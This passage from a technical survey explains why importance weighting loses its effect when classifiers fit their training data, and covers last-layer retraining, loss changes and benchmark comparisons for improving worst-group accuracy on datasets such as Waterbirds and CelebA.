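| 50 | 54.6 | −0.04 |
| 500 | 504.6 | −0.005 |

Without weights, the boundary would be at 0. The weight initially moves it almost a third of the way towards the majority example, but a difference of 4.6 between the margins barely shifts it once both are in the hundreds.

The margins keep growing because the loss never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss, but doesn't move the decision boundary.

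### Convergence to the maximum-margin classifier

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where the boundary ends up in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. After t steps, the parameters of a linear model are

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where θ̂ is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t, so it stops affecting the direction. The theorem assumes that:

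- some linear boundary separates the classes in the training data
- the loss is smooth, falls towards zero and has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does
- training uses full gradient descent with a fixed, small enough learning rate.

The theorem holds for any starting point. It does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, but Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights faded with Adam too.

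The closest examples determine the limit because the others soon have almost no influence on training. If two examples are at distances of 1 and 2 from the boundary and the parameters have a total size of 10, the margins are 10 and 20. The closer example's loss is then e^10, or about 22,000, times the other's. Giving the farther example a weight of 100 reduces this ratio to 220. Once the parameters double in size, the ratio is almost five million even with the weight.

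*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for why weights cannot change this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the extra copies do not change how far the closest examples are from any boundary.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove the result for any weights between 1/M and M in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They assume a linear model, separable data, exponential loss and a small constant learning rate. After t steps, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

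$$\frac{\ln n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \ln t}$$

Here n is the number of training examples and γ* is the largest possible margin. The KL divergence compares the weights, scaled to add up to 1, with p*, each example's contribution to the maximum-margin boundary. Upweighting the examples closest to that boundary can therefore make training converge faster without changing the boundary it converges to.

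If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights do have a permanent effect. They determine how the model fits the part of the data that it cannot separate.

Xu and colleagues also have a result for neural networks. The loss must have an exponential tail, the output must change smoothly with the parameters, and training must separate the data at some point. Multiplying all the parameters by c must also multiply the output by a fixed power of c, which rules out bias terms. Under these conditions, as the penalty on parameter size shrinks towards zero, the smallest margin relative to parameter size approaches its largest possible value, whatever the example weights. This is weaker than the linear result, because two networks with the same smallest margin can make different predictions on new examples.

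All these results describe a limit, which linear models approach very slowly. In the two-example case, raising the majority margin from 5 to 50 takes e^45 (more than 10^19) times as many steps. The theorems therefore do not explain why Byrd and Lipton saw the effect fade within hundreds of epochs. One possible reason is that a large network can give an upweighted example its extra margin by memorising it, which hardly affects the network's other predictions.

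### Why a larger model can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied memorisation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained models of different sizes, weighting each example by the inverse frequency of its combination of label and attribute. They varied the width of a network on CelebA, and the number of random features in a linear classifier, from 1 to 10,000, on Waterbirds. They computed these features from the output of a fixed, pretrained network.

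| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all the training data | 100% | Below 40% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 90 features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all the training data | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy improved with model size on both datasets. The large models classified every minority training example correctly, but they used patterns that did not carry over to new examples.

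Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose there are 2,700 majority and 300 minority examples. A shortcut gives the right label for every majority example and no minority example, while a genuine but noisy feature gives the right label for 80% of each group. The network must memorise the examples its chosen feature gets wrong, which is 300 for the shortcut and 600 for the genuine feature.

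| Training data | Memorised when using the shortcut | Memorised when using the genuine feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples | 300 | 600 |
| 300 from each group | 300 | 120 |

With all the data, a network that uses the shortcut has to memorise fewer examples than one that uses the genuine feature. Weights do not change either number, but discarding 2,400 majority examples reverses the order, so that the genuine feature requires less memorisation.

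A simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority, fitted this explanation. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while the largest models had about 45%. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the groups were equal in size, when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or when the shortcut was less informative than the genuine feature.

The accompanying theorem concerns a linear model with one genuine feature, one shortcut and N noise features, which the model can use to memorise examples. It assumes that:

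- there are at least 100 minority examples, and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them
- the genuine feature has a variance of at least 1 around the label
- the shortcut's variance is at most 1/(16 ln(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- the noise features' total variance is at most n_maj/360,000
- N is large enough.

The maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third, with high probability. A weighted model without noise features has a worst-group accuracy above three quarters when data is unlimited, the ratio of majority to minority examples is 2,000 to 1, the genuine feature has a variance of 1 and the shortcut has no noise. The theorem proves that a large model can do much worse than a small one, but only when there are at least 200,000 majority examples and the imbalance is far greater than the 19 to 1 in Waterbirds.

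When Sagawa and colleagues trained on balanced subsets, the effect of size reversed, and larger models had higher average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The smallest network, trained with weights on all the data, reached 74.4% and 88.7%.

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that increasing model size did no harm when networks were trained without weights. They trained image and language networks with ERM until the networks fitted nearly all the training data. Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and about the same on CelebA. Size made little difference among networks trained from scratch. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found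 that ERM did poorly at every size. Larger models lose the improvement that weights give smaller ones, but ERM never has that improvement because it doesn't use weights.

### Weights that change during training

Group DRO and many loss-based methods adjust their weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that these changing weights can still lose their effect.

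Suppose a linear model has two parameters that start at 0 and is trained on one example with inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. Many parameter settings fit this example exactly, including (2, 0) and (0, 2). But each step of gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount, whatever the example's weight is at that step, so the only exact fit that training can reach is (1, 1).

With more examples, every training step is a combination of the training inputs, and the example weights change only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, only one reachable parameter setting fits all the examples. Zhai and colleagues prove three versions of this result.

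| Model and loss | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Independent inputs; training loss falls to zero | Same parameters as ERM from the same start |
| Very wide, fully connected network, squared loss | Smooth activation functions; final-layer weights start at zero; independent gradients at the start; every example's weight settles at a positive value; small learning rate | Nearly the same predictions as ERM |
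| Linear, cross-entropy loss | Independent inputs; every example's weight settles at a positive value; small learning rate | Maximum-margin classifier |

An experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1, illustrates the first. ERM, inverse-frequency weighting and Group DRO all reached the same parameters.

The theorems apply only when all weights are positive. Subsetting removes much of the majority, which amounts to giving those examples a weight of zero, so the theorems do not apply to subsetting.

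There is also no result for wide networks trained without regularisation on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The proof for wide networks treats them as approximately linear in their parameters, an approximation that fails if the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume very long training and that ordinary networks may behave differently from very wide ones.

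### Regularisation

An ℓ2 penalty on the parameters stops the margins from growing without limit, so a shift of ln w keeps some of its effect. If a penalty held the majority margin at 5 in the two-example case, the boundary would stay near −0.32.

In Byrd and Lipton's tests, an ℓ2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is often used for the same purpose but does not penalise large parameters, and it did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

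The penalty has to be strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data almost perfectly. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. In their six-image test, the three methods ended with the same parameters under a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 gave them different parameters but kept the training loss above zero.

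In their 2019 experiments with Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues used penalties 1,000 times the default on CelebA and 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds. Worst-group training accuracy was still 93.4% on CelebA and 97.5% on Waterbirds, so a model can fit its worst group well without fitting the training data perfectly. On MultiNLI, however, stronger penalties either left worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

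Byrd and Lipton object that the amount of correction then depends on the penalty, which is unrelated to the target population. In the two-example case, a weight of 100 puts the boundary at −0.32 if the majority margin is 5 and at −0.19 if it is 10. The importance-weighting formula specifies the weight but not the penalty, so a developer has to tune them together. Alternatively, the developer can apply the weights to a part of the network too small to fit every example, such as the final layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the final-layer case.

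### Stopping early

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights help early in training. They reduce a network to the product of two matrices, WH. Each training example has its own column of features in H, and W turns features into class scores. Training can adjust both matrices freely. Half of the classes are majority classes, each with R times as many examples as a minority class.

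The model must learn to tell the majority classes from each other, the majority classes from the minority classes, and the minority classes from each other. Each of these distinctions has a strength σ in the matrix of training labels, which grows with the square root of the number of examples. For distinctions within the majority, σ is √R times as large as for those within the minority. The model's progress on a distinction, from near 0 to 1, is

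$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma e^{2\delta}-1)\,e^{-2\sigma t}}$$

where e^(−δ) is the size of the parameters at the start. When they start very small, the learning time is proportional to 1/σ, so ordinary training learns the majority distinctions √R times as fast.

Weights multiply the rate in the exponent. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give each minority example √R times the weight of a majority example, which exactly cancels the difference between the two groups. The distinction between majority and minority classes then takes slightly longer to learn than the others. The table compares the learning times of the slowest and fastest distinctions.

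| R | Ordinary training | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as long | 1.13 times |
| 100 | 10 times as long | 1.29 times |
| Any R | √R times as long | At most 1.41 times |

Full inverse-frequency weights, which use a factor of R instead of √R, would overcorrect in this model. By the same formula, minority distinctions would be learned √R times as fast as majority ones.

The theorem assumes squared loss, infinitely small training steps, at least as many features as classes, and small starting parameters aligned with the label matrix. Small random starting parameters gave similar results in simulations. The analysis covers only the training data. Training with and without weights ends at the same scores, so the benefit of weighting is temporary, as Byrd and Lipton found.

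Zhao and Thrampoulidis also used cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser to train a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits from MNIST, two with 100 images each and two with ten each. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, accuracy on all four digits had improved together by step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

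The choice of digits affected the timing. When the rare digits were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly almost from the start. Weighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination tested. The experiment explains why stopping early can preserve the benefit but gives no rule for when to stop.

### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of the loss and replace it with one that falls more slowly. Their polynomially tailed loss is

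$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

with another decreasing loss, such as a scaled cross-entropy, for smaller margins. With β = 1, the tail is 1/m^α, and a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it:

$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\big(m / w^{1/\alpha}\big)^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, an example with a weight of 100 needs a margin of 500 to have the same loss as an unweighted example with a margin of 5. In the two-example case, gradient descent brings the minority margin to 4.6 times the majority margin, because the ratio is the cube root of the weight. The boundary settles at −0.65 even as the margins keep growing.

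For any linearly separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with a small enough learning rate converges in direction to

$$\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, x_i\cdot\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

among the directions that classify every example correctly. The weights remain in this formula, unlike in the maximum-margin classifier.

A second theorem identifies weights that work well when α is 1 and there are τ majority examples for each minority example. Because the balance between the classes depends on the cube root of the weight, the minority's weight should be about τ³ instead of the usual τ. For an imbalance of 10 to 1, that is a weight of about 1,000. The theorem assumes two clusters of examples whose centres are vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, far more dimensions than examples, and a balanced test set. If the centre vectors are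 long enough, the test error approaches zero as the data and dimensions grow. With Gaussian noise and a severe enough imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least one eighth.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on real images, training networks without regularisation until they fitted all the training data. The tasks were telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and predicting hair colour from 2% of CelebA. With weights, the new loss was up to nine points more accurate than cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA improved accuracy further with the new loss, but made little difference with cross-entropy. Training was unstable at higher powers, so cubing the weights, as the theory recommends, may be impractical. With early stopping, the new loss did at least as well as cross-entropy.

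Wang and colleagues also compared the polynomial loss with the vector-scaling loss, which multiplies and shifts the model's scores by different amounts for each class. Zhai and colleagues note that only the multiplication changes where training ends up, for the same reason that only rescaling the margin has a lasting effect. On cats and dogs, the vector-scaling loss reached just 58.6% accuracy with settings from the published range, but after extensive tuning it was two points more accurate than the polynomial loss. On CelebA, where Wang and colleagues combined each loss with Group DRO, the polynomial loss was eight points better on the worst group. Cross-entropy on a balanced subset was also a strong competitor on both datasets, and it requires no new loss or choice of weights.

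## Why does retraining only the last layer help?

In a classification network, all layers but the last turn an input into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies these features by learned coefficients and adds the results to give each class a score. Last-layer retraining keeps the features fixed and fits new coefficients to data held out from the original training.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on held-out data balanced across groups. They argue that networks trained the ordinary way often learn the useful features but rely too heavily on the spurious ones. Suppose a bird classifier has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to 1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer's coefficients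 are 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network calls it a landbird. If retraining changes the coefficients to 2 and 0.2, the same bird scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the network classifies it correctly using the same features.

### Deep feature reweighting

The method works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels and discard examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one.
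3. Fit a logistic regression to the features of the remaining examples, with an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random subsets, and average the coefficients.

The balanced sets are small. The CelebA validation set contains 182 blond men, so each subset has 728 images, compared with the 162,770 used to train the network. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

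| Dataset | ERM | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Deep feature reweighting came close to Group DRO or beat it on three of the four datasets, without group labels for the training data. But it fits the last layer to the validation data, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for tuning should also use them to improve the model.

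They also found that refitting the last layer on the original training data worked significantly worse. This is probably because the network already classifies almost all of those examples correctly, including minority examples it has memorised, so refitting on them changes the last layer very little.

### The condition that the network learned the useful features

Kirichenko and colleagues studied what networks learn about birds by training them on several versions of Waterbirds and testing them on both the usual images and images of birds against a plain grey background.

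| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained on no birds with the "wrong" background recognised birds almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. But all these networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there.

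Another test used networks without this pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of training images, retraining the last layer worked nearly as well as training a network without the shortcut, even for cars and trucks.

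In some cases, the network never learns the useful feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer network that learns the spurious feature quickly but barely learns the useful one. A new last layer would then have little useful information to draw on.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with Group DRO. Retraining both last layers on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. After retraining, no method designed to help small groups beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. Retraining generally did not improve the best Group DRO models, which suggests that Group DRO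 mainly finds better last-layer coefficients for much the same features.

Regularisation seems to work in a similar way. On CelebA, networks trained without an ℓ2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards. The strong penalties that Group DRO needed on the image datasets therefore probably improved the last layer more than the features.

The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. A newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after refitting. A standard ImageNet network reached 88.2% on Waterbirds when only a new last layer was trained on the bird images, compared with 92.9% when the whole network had been trained on them. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. On satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look very different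 from ImageNet images, training on the target data consistently improved the features.

Refitting the last layer can also be much less effective than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on shape instead of texture, using images with the original texture removed. On images where shape and texture conflicted, refitting the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%.

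### Class balancing without group labels

Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for the held-out data. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much group balance matters. They started with 92 CelebA images from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. When they kept a quarter of the blond men, the set had 23 blond men, 161 blond women and 92 images from each of the other two groups. On average across four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the total gain over ERM.

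They therefore tried balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy, using the four-group version of CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training of the whole network | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
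| Fine-tuning on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuning on random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| New last layer, balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes was almost as good as balancing the groups on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but much worse on CelebA and on MultiNLI, whose classes were already balanced.

The two fine-tuning methods adjust the existing last layer on a small part of the held-out data. One selects the examples on which the finished network and an earlier version disagree most, much like the uncertainty-based methods described earlier. It needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, although it still uses group labels for tuning. Choosing examples at random worked about as well on CivilComments and only four points worse on CelebA, so much of the improvement on CelebA did not depend on which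 examples were chosen.

LaBonte and colleagues also split the training data, training the network on 95% and refitting the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, though it fell on MultiNLI. They called this a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or labels. They could not explain why it helped, given that both parts of the data had the same shortage of minority examples.

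### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaced the group labels with weights based on the network's errors. They train the network on 80% of the data and refit the last layer on the remaining 20%, giving each held-out example the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

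Here p̂ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class, and γ sets how much more weight examples with low p̂ get. With γ at 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 has 42 times the weight of one in the same class with p̂ = 0.95. A separate penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one, which protects accuracy on the majority.

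Unlike Just Train Twice, automatic feature reweighting does not have to stop training the first network early, because even a fully trained network makes errors on minority examples it has not seen. On Waterbirds, the four groups make up between 1% and 73% of the training data, but with γ at 4.4, their shares of the total weight were between 15% and 31%.

The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 73.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 86.7% and 72.6% for Just Train Twice. It added 6% to ordinary training time, while Just Train Twice added 205%. The method still uses group labels to tune γ and the penalty, but may need very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples gave almost the full gain, whereas deep feature reweighting overfitted those five and did worse than ERM.

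On CelebA it reached only 82.0%. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is about 14 times the size of the group of blond men, so any setting of γ gave either too little weight to the blond men or too much to the other group. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the most balanced weights possible from the class labels and the first network's predictions, but it could not balance the groups either. Retraining on the same held-out data with weights based on the true groups gave 86%. This limitation would affect any method that sets weights from errors and class labels alone, including Just Train Twice.

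A possible remedy is to select equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified examples. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, did this within each class, taking the correctly classified examples with the lowest loss and the misclassified examples with the highest loss. On a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of backgrounds matched the bird, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 76.4% for automatic feature reweighting. When 70% matched, it gave 79.7%, below the 84.4% for ERM. When the shortcut is weak, many errors have other causes, so selecting misclassified examples does not balance the groups.

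### The neural-collapse hypothesis

Hill and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the "free lunch" paper, set out to explain that result in December 2025. They started with neural collapse, in which the features of a class's training examples move towards the class average late in training. Most examples in a class belong to its majority group, so the average mainly reflects that group, and a last layer fitted to collapsed features could be biased against the minority.

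Features of held-out examples do not collapse in this way. A new last layer fitted to them would, with enough training, approach the maximum-margin classifier. Under some conditions, this classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy. Under those conditions, retraining could help even when the held-out data have the same imbalance as the training data.

They measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages:

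$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

K is the number of classes, the two Σs are covariance matrices, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and † marks a generalised inverse. A value of 0 means complete collapse. Storing the matrices would have taken 144 to 425 gibibytes of memory, depending on the dataset, so Hill and colleagues estimated the value from a few random vectors, which took less than 4 mebibytes.

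The evidence went against the hypothesis at each step:

- The measure fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.
- A group's smallest margin in the held-out data was a poor guide to its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.
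- The new last layer was still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, as one would expect from the slow convergence that Soudry and colleagues proved.

### Better group balance in the held-out data

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation by varying the group ratio, the size of the minority groups divided by that of the majority groups. They set it to values from 0.05 to 1 in the training data and, separately, in the held-out data. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data at each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the networks without a new last layer on the held-out examples.

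Retraining the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and accuracy fell when the ratio was lower. Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The average correlation between the two accuracies was 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. Swin, a network with a different design, gave similar results on the two image datasets.

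Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite later work showing that the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples, which may also be why inverse-frequency weighting did worse than ERM there.

They also tested the datasets with the usual group ratios. Without class balancing, retraining the last layer was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets. With class balancing, it reached about the same worst-group accuracy as the best class-balanced network, even when the original network was poor. For example, upweighting the rare class while training the whole network worked badly on CelebA, but refitting the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Long training with upweighting or upsampling can make a large network's worst-group accuracy collapse, and refitting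 a linear layer on fixed features avoids this instability.

This accounts for much of the "free lunch". LaBonte and colleagues had balanced classes by upsampling, which works poorly for whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, so their comparison exaggerated the benefit of retraining the last layer. For their main Waterbirds result, they retrained it on half the validation set, in which the backgrounds are evenly split. When Hill and colleagues held out part of the Waterbirds training set instead, retraining did not clearly beat the best class-balanced network. It did clearly beat that baseline in one case on CelebA and two on CivilComments, so which examples are held out may matter as well.

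Automatic feature reweighting fits the same explanation because its weights make the held-out data effectively more balanced. When γ is 0, the method is the same as class-balanced retraining. It remains unexplained why ordinary training learns the useful features at all when a shortcut is available.

### The right weight for a small held-out set

Weights can lose their effect when a model fits every training example. A last layer retrained on held-out data often cannot fit every example if it has fewer features than there are examples, so the weights can still have an effect. The classical weight is the ratio of the class sizes, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe as optimal when data are unlimited. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar show in *Thumb on the Scale* that a small held-out set calls for a larger weight.

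Let d be the number of features, n the number of held-out examples and δ = d/n. The minority class has a share π₊ of the examples and the majority a share π₋. The weight on the minority that gives both classes the same error rate is

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta} = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2}$$

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of minority and majority examples. The second form, which follows by rearranging the first, is the classical ratio after subtracting half the number of features from each count. With 100 minority examples, 400 majority examples and 100 features, the weight is 350/50, or 7, instead of 4.

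| Features | δ | Weight that equalises the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Near 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 150 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 200 or more | 0.4 or more | None |

The limit is δ = 2π₊, where there are twice as many features as minority examples. Above it, the minority's error is higher than the majority's at every weight.

The larger weight corrects for overfitting. The last layer adapts to chance patterns in the held-out examples, so those examples lie farther on the correct side of the boundary than new ones will. This effect is stronger for the minority class, which has fewer examples, so a boundary that looks fair on the held-out data is too close to that class on new data.

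The formula assumes that each class's features are Gaussian, with the same spread in every direction and centres on opposite sides of the origin. It also assumes square loss, ½(m − 1)² for an example with margin m, and is exact only in the limit where n and d grow together with δ fixed. The weight gives the lowest possible error for the worse-off class if raising the weight always lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's.

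Solving the paper's equations for the example with 100 features, and class centres four standard deviations apart, gives these error rates on new data:

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsetting | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Most of the improvement for the minority comes from the classical weight. Increasing the weight from 4 to 7 closes the gap, almost entirely by raising the majority's error, which is the levelling down described earlier. Stromberg and colleagues say that the larger weight strongly outperforms the classical one in this setting, but the equations give only a small gain for the worse-off class.

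If the classes are far enough apart, the formula overcorrects, and using no weights is better. In this example, that happens when the centres are more than about seven standard deviations apart, where the error is already around 0.2%.

Subsetting does badly because it leaves only 200 examples to fit 100 features, which raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. Its disadvantage shrinks as the held-out set grows, and with unlimited data the two methods are equivalent. Subsetting can do better in practice than this theory predicts. When Hill and colleagues balanced groups rather than classes on CelebA, subsetting consistently beat both upsampling and upweighting for refitting the last layer.

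### Tests of the weight on images

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on recognising straight hair in CelebA photos, where 21% of people have it, and on telling aeroplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes making up 9% of the images. They refitted the last layer with square loss on random samples of different sizes, ten times for each size.

The networks had up to 512 features, but most of these varied very little. Stromberg and colleagues therefore set d to the number of independent directions that captured 99% of the variation, which was three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, and the recommended weight depends on it. The recommended weight is 5.3 instead of the classical 3.8 for 20 CelebA images, and 21.5 instead of 10.1 for 20 CIFAR-10 images.

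With 20 images, the larger weights gave a clearly lower error for the worse-off class on both tasks, though a CIFAR-10 sample of that size contains only one or two aeroplanes. With 1,000 CelebA images, the two weights were almost the same, and neither was the best in practice, perhaps because the validation and test images differ slightly. In a third task, telling deer from horses, the features varied in nine directions and deer made up 17% of the data. With 20 images, δ was 0.45, above the limit of 0.34, and no weight up to 60 equalised the errors.

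## How large are the gains when methods are compared on equal terms?

Most of the figures so far come from researchers testing their own method against others, with different networks, tuning and access to group labels. Gains are generally smaller in larger comparisons, which train every method on the same data with a similar tuning budget. The most recent broad comparison found almost no gains for demographic groups.

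### A 2026 comparison across demographic groups

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. They tuned every method separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and averaged the results over five runs. As a baseline, they used the ERM model that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. For every other method, they looked first for a model that beat the baseline on both groups, then for one that helped only the worse-off group.

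The table shows the worse-off group's score, measured by accuracy for most datasets and by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the two skin disease datasets. Random augmentation distorts the training images at random, regardless of group.

| Dataset | Groups | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Sex | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
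| UTKFace | Race | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| FairFace | Sex | 66.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Facet | Sex | 64.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | Age | 84.7 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Fitz17k (skin) | Skin type | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 84.2 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 84.5 |

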